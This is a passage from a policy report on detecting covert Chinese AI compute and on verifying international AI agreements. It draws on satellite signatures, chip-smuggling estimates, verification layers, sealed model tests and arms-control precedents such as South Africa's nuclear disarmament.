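Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch AI's data, lists 86 sites, only three of them Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider, a company that sells intelligence, describes a national network of more than 250 Chinese AI data centres. The two sources may define a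 site differently, but the public database clearly leaves out most Chinese sites. A secret site could therefore be hard to pick out among hundreds of unfamiliar buildings.

### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how these signs change as a site shrinks. A centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, but its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look odd.

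A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW and can use the kind of air-cooled machinery found at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Smaller data centres are also harder to identify by their electricity use. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in the world, probably an undercount because many Chinese ones are missing. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. Even if outsiders obtained a Chinese utility's records, a site with its own generators would not appear in them.

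The best evidence for a dividing line at 10 MW comes from a program for identifying data centres that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Four sites is a tiny sample, and even a program that could find half of all small sites would miss all four one time in 16.

The strength of the evidence from the perfect score on large sites also depends on how many there were, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not report. If there were 20, a program that misses one large site in ten on average would still have a 12 percent chance of finding them all. They acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

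Searching a whole country is also harder than sorting a sample. If analysts ran such a program on 100,000 large Chinese buildings and it wrongly flagged one in 200, they would have to rule out 500 buildings, perhaps to find one real site.

### Deliberate concealment

All these results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying, outsiders cannot rule out hidden centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They add that researchers have barely studied active concealment.

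*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines in detail whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100s on the seabed. The site would need about 150 MW, which a submarine cable could easily carry, and the sea would cool the chips. In most open coastal waters, the warm water rising from a depth of 35 metres would be too diluted for satellites to detect. China has some of the necessary experience, since the company Highlander runs commercial undersea data centres off Hainan.

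Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the site's transformers, but probably only from within 5 to 20 kilometres. That is inside China's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency, so the sound alone would not identify a data centre.

Repairs would be the biggest problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, by unplugging a connector or cleaning a fibre. A state could instead install many spare chips and links, at great cost. It would also have to lay the power cable, which only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can do, and other states can track those ships.

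Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would more likely hide its chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Lorries could deliver the equipment to a factory without attracting attention, and technicians could walk in to make repairs. A large substation and heavy cooling would also look normal at a smelter or chemical plant. Some big, undisguised data centres also lack the usual signs. Epoch AI found that Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of AI chips, though it expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

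A state could also train one model across many small sites. Baker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that as developers get better at this, inspectors will find it harder to locate hidden computing. For example, if outsiders had a 60 percent chance of noticing one large site but only a 5 percent chance of noticing each of ten small ones, their chance of finding at least one of the ten would be about 40 percent. But slower connections between the sites would leave chips idle some of the time, and ten sites would need more people who could reveal the secret.

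### Counting chips

Analysts can also look for a hidden program by starting from the number of chips sold. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory they need, so analysts can estimate total production. They can then subtract the chips whose owners they know and see how many are left.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the companies and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could account for all but about a million of these, and they treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit rules out very little, because it is ten times the size of a 100,000-chip site.

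The word "traced" also overstates the method's precision. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says the group allocates chips to owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Nobody follows individual chips to a building. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing just 15 percent of the chips. A chip with a known owner could still end up in a secret project if a government requisitioned it.

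Smuggling makes the count for China less certain. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached this range in two ways. It first added up the diverted or missing chips described in court cases and press reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI reduced the total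 to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

Epoch AI also made a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. The first method gave a middle estimate of 530,000 chips and the second gave 700,000. The agreement is reassuring but not decisive, because both methods depend partly on guesses about what reporters and prosecutors missed. For the first method, Epoch AI assumed that anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of diverted chips had been discovered.

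Later evidence suggests a large trade but does not establish a precise total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In September 2026, C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit trade, described routes that were still open, including purchases by universities.

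Most smuggled chips probably went to ordinary companies that wanted to train or run their own models. But a secret project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 15 percent of the smuggled computing power in Epoch AI's middle estimate. The gap between Epoch's low and high estimates is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 13 such projects.

Chinese production would make the count of chips even less reliable. Makers, shippers and customs offices keep records of foreign chips, but there may be no records outside China of a chip that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes. Outsiders can find the factories, which are larger and harder to hide than data centres, but they have to guess how many chips they make.

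Analysts who knew exactly how many silicon wafers a factory processed could still miss enough chips for a large secret project if they didn't know what share of the chips worked. For example, a factory that processed 20,000 wafers a year with 60 chips on each would produce 360,000 working chips if 30 percent worked and 600,000 if 50 percent did. Even if each chip did only half the work of an H100, the difference would be equivalent to 120,000 H100s. However, Chinese chips are less efficient and need more electricity and cooling for the same work, so a site full of them would probably be easier to see.

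The AI Futures Project has estimated how much AI computing power China could hide from an American government that was actively looking. According to the group's figures, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, if Beijing began diverting chips a year before an agreement, it could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the size of the covert project in the scenario branch described earlier. That estimate does not account for the chance that someone would discover the project later. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar share, 1.5 percent. Members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan and say they remain very uncertain.

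### What a hidden site could train

The size of a hidden site limits the models it can train. An H100, counted as before at 10^15 operations a second, performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent of full speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Training compute in 90 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | About the same as DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | One and a half times the largest released Chinese models |
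| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | About 15 times the largest released Chinese models |

The largest released Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a hidden site of the smallest size that satellites reliably find could train a larger model in three months. A site with 100,000 chips would reach three times the 10^26 threshold in China's draft export rules. Every figure in the third column would double if the secret project trained with shorter, 8-bit numbers and still reached 40 percent of full speed. Epoch AI says most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, and it counts an H100 as performing about 2 × 10^15 operations a second with them.

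On the other hand, a laboratory needs chips for experiments, failed runs and testing. A site with 10,000 chips that spent half its time on these would need six months for the run in the table. But the project could instead take the published weights of Kimi K3 and train them further for a military purpose, which might need far less computing power than training a new model.

### What it means to find nothing

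Suppose American analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that China has a covert project of a certain size, and an 80 percent chance that they would find it if it existed. If they search and find nothing, the formula given earlier for public silence lowers their estimate of the chance that the project exists to about 5 percent.

If the analysts lost some of their sources and their chance of finding a real project dropped to 40 percent, finding nothing would lower their estimate only to about 13 percent. Even if China had done nothing new, the Americans would think a covert project more than twice as likely as they would with better sources.

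A loss of this size is easy to imagine. Suppose satellites have a 40 percent chance of revealing the project, chip records 50 percent and human sources one in three. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 0.2,

so the analysts have an 80 percent chance of finding it. If China then switches to its own chips and stops its researchers from travelling, the analysts might have only the satellites left, and their chance would fall to 40 percent.

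In practice, sources of evidence are not fully independent. A military base could hide the building, the deliveries and the staff all at once, so the combined chance of detection could be well below 80 percent. The chance also depends on the project's size. A figure of 80 percent might be reasonable for a project with 100,000 chips in one place, but it would be far too high for one with 1,000. A report that "no covert project has been found" is therefore of little use unless it also gives the size of the smallest project the search could have detected.

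### Knowing what runs inside

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner does with it. Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses a site, even in the United States, where cloud companies rent out their chips under secret contracts. From outside, a data centre used to train a new model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions.

Beijing might therefore not need a hidden building. To train the imaginary Heron in secret, it could reserve half of a data centre that Alibaba already advertises, move the ordinary customers elsewhere and put guards on some of the doors. Satellites would show the same fans and substation as before, and the chip count would not change. Even licensed sales would give Washington little control over such use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that the conditions on exports of Nvidia's H200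 chips are difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

Comparing China's supply of computing power with the demand for it might hint at hidden centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* introduces two estimates of the country's total, one from counting chips and the other from working out how much computing China's known models need. If the first were much larger than the second, secret work could explain part of the difference, but so could idle chips, poor management or a mistake in either estimate. Both estimates would have to be much more precise to reveal a difference of 100,000 chips.

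Intercepted communications would probably add less than expected. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building. Only occasional transfers, such as new data or copies of the model, need to cross an outside network, and the operators can avoid even those by disconnecting the site and carrying the files by hand. Interception might still pick up communications by people around the project, such as an official asking a power company for more electricity. Sensors that detect vibration or electromagnetic emissions can help confirm a suspected underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are of little use for searching a whole country.

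Mistaking an innocent site for a secret AI project could be dangerous. Suppose analysts investigate 100 buildings, 20 of which contain a secret project. Their methods correctly identify 80 percent of those 20, but also wrongly identify 10 percent of the other 80. Their list would contain 16 real projects and eight innocent sites, so one in three would be wrong. That might be good enough for deciding where to point a satellite next, but a government that relied on threats to bomb a rival's data centres would need much better evidence.

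Pictures do not show what the model can do, who ordered it or whether it works, but a human source could reveal this. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make such sources more valuable. It predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap, spread large amounts of false information and perhaps weaken the security of electronic messages. The CIA has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it fits a secret AI program, where the most important facts are stored in the computers and known to a few hundred people. Recruiting one of those people would be slow and risky if they could not travel. The article also warns that security services may use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will act, so a strong Chinese model could help Beijing keep the program secret.

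## Studies of how an agreement could be verified

An agreement to limit AI would need regular evidence that no covert project exists, which is much harder to get than a single discovery of one by spies. The United States and China have no treaty that limits AI development, so the studies of how to verify one propose designs, and engineers have tested few of the components.

### Four questions for inspectors

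*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides verification into four questions. Did the declared computing produce the models the state says it did? Do those models comply with the rules? Are the declared data centres also used for undeclared work? Do undeclared data centres exist? The paper covers only large efforts, which use thousands of AI chips for several months.

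A state that wanted to cheat would choose the violation that inspectors were least likely to detect. If they would detect a false account of a training run 95 percent of the time, a forbidden model 90 percent, secret work in a known data centre 80 percent and a hidden data centre 30 percent, the state would hide a data centre. Inspectors would then detect the cheating only 30 percent of the time, however good their other checks were.

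Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that they focus mostly on ensuring that monitored chips are used only as agreed. The proposals include less on finding hidden chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect that task to become impossible first as the computing power needed for dangerous models falls.

### Six layers on a military base

The RAND paper describes six "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle be enough to answer all four questions. But would they still work if China signed an agreement and then trained the successor to Heron, the imaginary Beijing model, in a guarded hall on a military base?

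The first layer is inside the chip. Many chips have a feature called secure boot, which blocks any system software that an approved party has not signed. Approved software could then keep a signed record of everything the chip trained. This would work as well on a base as anywhere else, and inspectors would only have to enter now and then to check a few chips for tampering. But a classified program would probably use many chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make, so American inspectors would have to trust security features built by the people they were checking. Even chips from companies with no wish to cheat are not secure enough. Baker and colleagues cite 55 flaws that came to light in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security features. They put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion. This layer therefore fails for a program that already has its chips.

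Network taps, the second layer, are devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors compare the sample with what the declared work should have produced. Engineers could add simple taps to existing data centres, but the best version needs redesigned equipment next to the chips. The taps are also useless if the owner encrypts the traffic and keeps the key. A military operator would surely encrypt it, and would see a foreign device on its cables as a spying tool. This layer could work only if Beijing permanently accepted the taps.

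The third layer measures the chips from outside, mainly by how much electricity they use. Inspectors also rerun random pieces of the declared training on computers they trust, to see whether they get the same results. They then check whether the declared work accounts for all the power used. A power meter reveals much less than a network tap, so an army might tolerate it, but its measurements are imprecise. If they could be off by 10 percent, a site with 100,000 chips could secretly use 10,000 of them, enough to train a model larger than any China has released. To rerun the training, inspectors would need the code and data that the base exists to keep secret, so an agreement would probably end up with only the meters.

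The remaining layers depend on people. A whistleblower program would let staff report violations in confidence, and would give them regular meetings with inspectors so that the state could not easily silence them. It needs no new technology. Large models also need large teams, with OpenAI listing 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 300 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent. If fear of prison cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one report would fall to 26 percent. Biopreparat, which had thousands of staff, suggests that the true figure can be lower still. Under the State Secrets Law, telling a foreign inspector about classified work would be a crime, so this layer would fail unless Beijing wrote an exemption into law.

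Interviews, the fifth layer, let inspectors find conflicts between the stories of people who don't intend to reveal anything. They would still be of some use on a base, but less, because the hosts could coach the staff and decide who appeared. Inspectors would do better if they could ask for people by name, and they could find some names in the author lists of papers that Chinese laboratories published before the closure.

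National intelligence is the only one of the six that needs no Chinese consent, so it would remain available by default. It is uncertain how well it would work, and other countries would struggle to check what an intelligence agency told them. Still, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

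Six layers of verification would be less reliable under military control, because a single commander would control the chips, the cables, the meters and the staff. If each layer independently had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 98 percent. If one order could defeat the first five layers, the chance would fall to 50 percent.

### The first list

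Any such system begins with a baseline declaration, the state's own list of its sites and chips. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* explains that nuclear inspectors test such a list for correctness and completeness. A list is correct if everything on it is as described, and complete if nothing is missing. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the sites and counting. To test completeness, they need another record to compare with the list.

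An open industry leaves such records, including company accounts, building permits, customs forms and statements to investors. If the Chinese state had worked in secret for five years, many of its newer chips might appear in none of them. Foreign estimates of China's smuggled chips already differ by more than a million H100-equivalents. If China's true total were 2 million and Beijing declared 1.6 million, outsiders would find the figure reasonable and miss 400,000 chips.

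Inspectors would need to establish the baseline only once if they could track every new chip from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten think that is feasible now, because so few factories can make advanced chips, and production could stop at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. Hidden chips would slowly wear out. If 10 percent failed each year and the project could not replace them, a hidden stock of 100,000 would shrink to about 59,000 in five years, but better training methods could easily make up for that loss.

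South Africa is the most encouraging example of a late baseline. It had secretly built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA in September 1991. Its first declaration did not mention the weapons. A team of senior inspectors began checking the declared material that November. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995) recount in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* that the team examined operating and accounting records from the time and analysed the material. The work took months and depended on South African officials opening closed plants and old archives.

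The inspectors could also use physics. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a product rich in the isotope uranium-235 and a waste that is poor in it, but the total amount of the isotope stays the same. The amount of product is therefore

feed × (*f* − *w*) / (*p* − *w*),

where *f*, *w* and *p* are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, the waste and the product. With 100 tonnes of natural uranium (0.711 percent), a product of 90 percent and waste of 0.3 percent, a plant makes about 458 kilograms. If the waste is really 0.4 percent, it makes only 347. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the waste thus hides or invents about 110 kilograms, enough for roughly two simple bombs.

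In September 1992 the IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" in these balances at two South African enrichment plants, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. It did not report a weapons program, which President F. W. de Klerk disclosed in March 1993. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes how the agency added weapons experts to its team and South Africa invited it to every site of the old program. By September 1993, after counting the highly enriched uranium that had gone into weapons, the inspectors could say that the amount the pilot plant might have produced matched the declared amount. Work on the low-enriched uranium continued, and the agency did not conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use until its statement for 2010. Part of that delay was legal, since the IAEA draws this conclusion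 only for states that have also accepted a protocol giving inspectors wider access, which South Africa did in 2002.

The inspectors had found an inconsistency, but they could not explain it until the government did. That government had already given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it had. A Chinese government with a working AI program that it meant to keep would have much less reason to open its archives.

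AI would also give inspectors less to measure. They could count chips and read serial numbers, but computing leaves no waste that shows how a chip was used last year. Electricity records would help a little. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, 100,000 chips use 876 gigawatt-hours a year. If the site had been supplied with 1,100 gigawatt-hours, the hosts would have to explain a difference large enough to run about 26,000 more chips. On a military base, they could attribute it to the radar and the bunkers.

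### Twenty-eight mechanisms, eight for covert projects

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher (2026) examines how governments could verify compliance with a ban on research as well as on large training runs. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He lists 28 mechanisms, of which twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five apply to declared chips, and three are ways to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. The other eight target covert projects. The last column of the table applies these eight to a Chinese military project.

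| Mechanism | Readiness | Against a classified Chinese project |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Ready; American financial regulators have paid over $2 billion in rewards | Asylum for the whole family might tempt a few who could get out |
| Intelligence on known suspects | Ready | Useful if analysts knew the staff before the closure |
| Intelligence to find unknown suspects | Ready, but harder than for nuclear weapons | Weak against small sites |
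| Interviews with researchers and officials | Ready | Depends on whom Beijing produces |
| International search warrants | Treaty precedent, never used | Strong on paper; Beijing could stall at the gate |
| Orders from leaders to comply | Possible at once, but not a check in itself | Worthless if the leaders ordered the project |
| Lie detection | Unreliable; needs research | At best a reason to look further |
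| Sting operations | Police use them routinely | Very dangerous for agents inside China |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the precedent for warrants. It lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows whether a great power would comply by opening a secret base within days.

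Most of the other 20 mechanisms work only on organisations or chips that are already known. For example, independent experts could test a country's models for unexplained jumps in ability, but, as Scher acknowledges, they can't test a model whose existence is secret. One of the 20 could still hamper a covert project. If inspectors reviewed the methods in every training run on monitored computers, the project could not use a secret discovery at a big declared data centre and would have to train on its own hidden chips.

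The discovery of a new method would be almost impossible to detect. About half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100s, according to a study that Scher cites. He calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence to work best against them. The mechanisms that need years of research, mainly checks on what chips are doing, would help least with a covert project.

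### Why inspections can threaten the inspected

States might refuse even a workable system of checks. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to inspections that could prove their restraint and spare both sides a very costly arms race. They argue that an inspector who sees enough of a base to rule out cheating also sees where its defences are weak, what else is there and how to attack it.

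In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches. They first ask when a deal can hold without any inspections, so that the watcher has only spies and satellites. Let λ be the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that the watcher notices it if it has not yet succeeded, *S* the value that both sides save by avoiding an arms race, *G* the cheat's gain from success and *k* the cost of the work. Leaving out the small discount for future gains, the deal can hold if

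(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. If λ is 10 percent, *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, the deal holds as long as τ is at least 17 percent. Intelligence that would notice a project 25 percent of the time is then enough without inspectors. If one state makes its program secret and τ drops to 10 percent, the deal fails, even though neither state has become more aggressive.

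Inspections could raise τ again, but there is a second condition: inspectors must not learn so much that their government would do better to break the deal and use what they learned. For example, a walk around the fence might raise τ only to 13 percent, while a tour of the halls might raise it to 40 percent but also show the Americans exactly where to aim. In that case, no amount of access would meet both conditions.

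Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War even though, they argue, it had nothing to hide by then. It feared that the United States would use what the inspectors saw to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. Other scholars blame domestic politics for the failures. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty because no acceptable inspection would satisfy them. The two explanations are hard to separate, but the warship agreement is good evidence for theirs, since the same rivals could agree when inspections weren't needed.

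The argument fits a classified AI program closely. An American inspector on the base would learn its location and power supply, and some American strategists have proposed threatening to bomb such sites. An honest baseline count of the chips might reveal thousands of smuggled Nvidia processors and give American prosecutors evidence, so Beijing would probably want an amnesty before declaring them. The inspector would also meet the staff, whom the CIA would like to recruit. China could therefore refuse entry even if it had not broken the agreement, and American analysts would not know why it had refused.

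Limits on AI are in one respect harder to verify than Coe and Vaynman's model implies. They assume that a state can prove its restraint if it opens its territory widely enough. That is reasonable for tanks, but a state that opened every base could still keep a copy of Heron on a hard drive and a few thousand chips in a warehouse. AI also has many civilian uses, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states are reluctant to limit a military technology if they would lose valuable civilian uses too.

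### Sealed tests

Engineers' partial answer is to automate the inspection. Some chips support Confidential Computing, a feature that locks data so that only one agreed program can use it. China would put Heron into the locked area and the Americans would put in their test questions. Only the result would come out, so neither side would see the other's material. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the group OpenMined.

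Yes-or-no answers would release far too little information to steal the model. Each answer is one bit, and Heron's 3-terabyte file contains 24 trillion bits. A thousand answers a day for ten years would release less than a six-millionth of the file.

But both sides would have to trust the machine. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break today's versions. They suggest a separate building where China controls everything that leaves and the other side supplies and guards the computers. The results could also be military secrets, since Washington would learn from a failed test for hacking ability that China had a cyberweapon. And a sealed test applies only to a model that China has handed over, so it eases the conflict between transparency and security for declared work but does not help find undeclared work.

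*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends giving inspectors more physical access until the technology is ready. That would bring back the problem the sealed test was meant to solve, because inspectors in the building would see more than the sealed test would reveal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has a cruder solution. If inspectors can't be sure what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This check probably exposes the fewest secrets, since chips that are switched off reveal nothing about Heron. But the owner loses the use of the chips, which a government would accept only if it feared the technology more than its rival.

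China could reduce the exposure further by moving its declared chips off military land, so that inspectors could visit them without passing sites such as missile stores.

### One authority over the chips

Some of the same studies suggest that a state takeover could help the prospects for an agreement. An agreement is simpler when fewer parties have to keep it. If ten Chinese companies each had a 5 percent chance a year of secretly breaking the rules, the chance of at least one violation in a year would be 40 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single program that was as likely to cheat as each company. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if all the chips were in one place, the operator could also cut the power to them from a single point. And nobody would have to ask whether a rogue company or the government was behind a violation, a question that could stop an agreement with private firms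 from working.

These advantages would help Beijing keep a promise but not prove that it had done so, and the same authority that controls the chips would control the evidence about them. Rival companies watch each other, complain to regulators and hire each other's engineers. A merged program would end most of that. The program's chance of cheating could also be far higher than 5 percent, because a violation would now be state policy.

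The two claims are compatible, since the first is about secrecy and the second about central control. A centralised program might be easier to bind than today's scattered companies if China declared it and kept its chips on a few known campuses, but a hidden one would be the hardest case. If the two governments agreed on a baseline while the companies still published accounts and bought chips abroad, inspectors would have records to check it against. After years of closure, nobody outside China could test the baseline.

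Verification may not be the main obstacle to an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must first be seriously open to a deal, and that they do not seem to be at present. An essay in War on the Rocks gives more reason for hope, because states have reached arms agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Neither is specifically about AI. If the first is right, even a perfect sealed test would go unused, but governments that became willing to negotiate would still need years to build one.

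### Agreements that need little visibility

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need. Five need little or no access: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three need inspectors inside data centres, chip factories or AI companies, and two need special features in the chips. Possible agreements can also be ranked by the access needed to verify them.

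| Agreement | What the other side must be able to see | Prospects with a classified Chinese program |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Nothing in advance | Good |
| No AI attacks on hospitals or power grids | Damage in its own networks | Fair, if it can trace the attacker |
| Proof that a named model passed a safety test | One model, through a sealed test | Fair, once the technology works |
| Limit on the number of giant data centres | Buildings, power lines and cooling | Fair for open sites, poor for buried ones |
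| Limit on training compute | Every large group of chips and its use | Poor without a credible baseline |
| Halt to frontier research | Small groups of chips, code and people | Very poor |

A hotline such as the US–China channel for AI incidents needs no inspection because it does not prohibit either side from doing anything. Either side can ignore a message it does not believe.

Limits on deployment can work if the victims of a violation can detect it. Like the 1963 nuclear test ban, a ban on AI attacks against hospitals would cover only acts that outsiders can detect. But a hospital that loses its computers may not know whether a state, a criminal or a runaway AI agent was responsible. By contrast, nobody outside the command room could see a state break a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

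Proof about a single model could go further than either of these. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can skip some of the four questions if a state wants to show only what it did, not what it refrained from doing. Beijing could let a sealed test confirm that Heron refuses to help build a biological weapon, without listing its other models or saying where Heron runs. The Americans could verify that one fact about Heron without a baseline.
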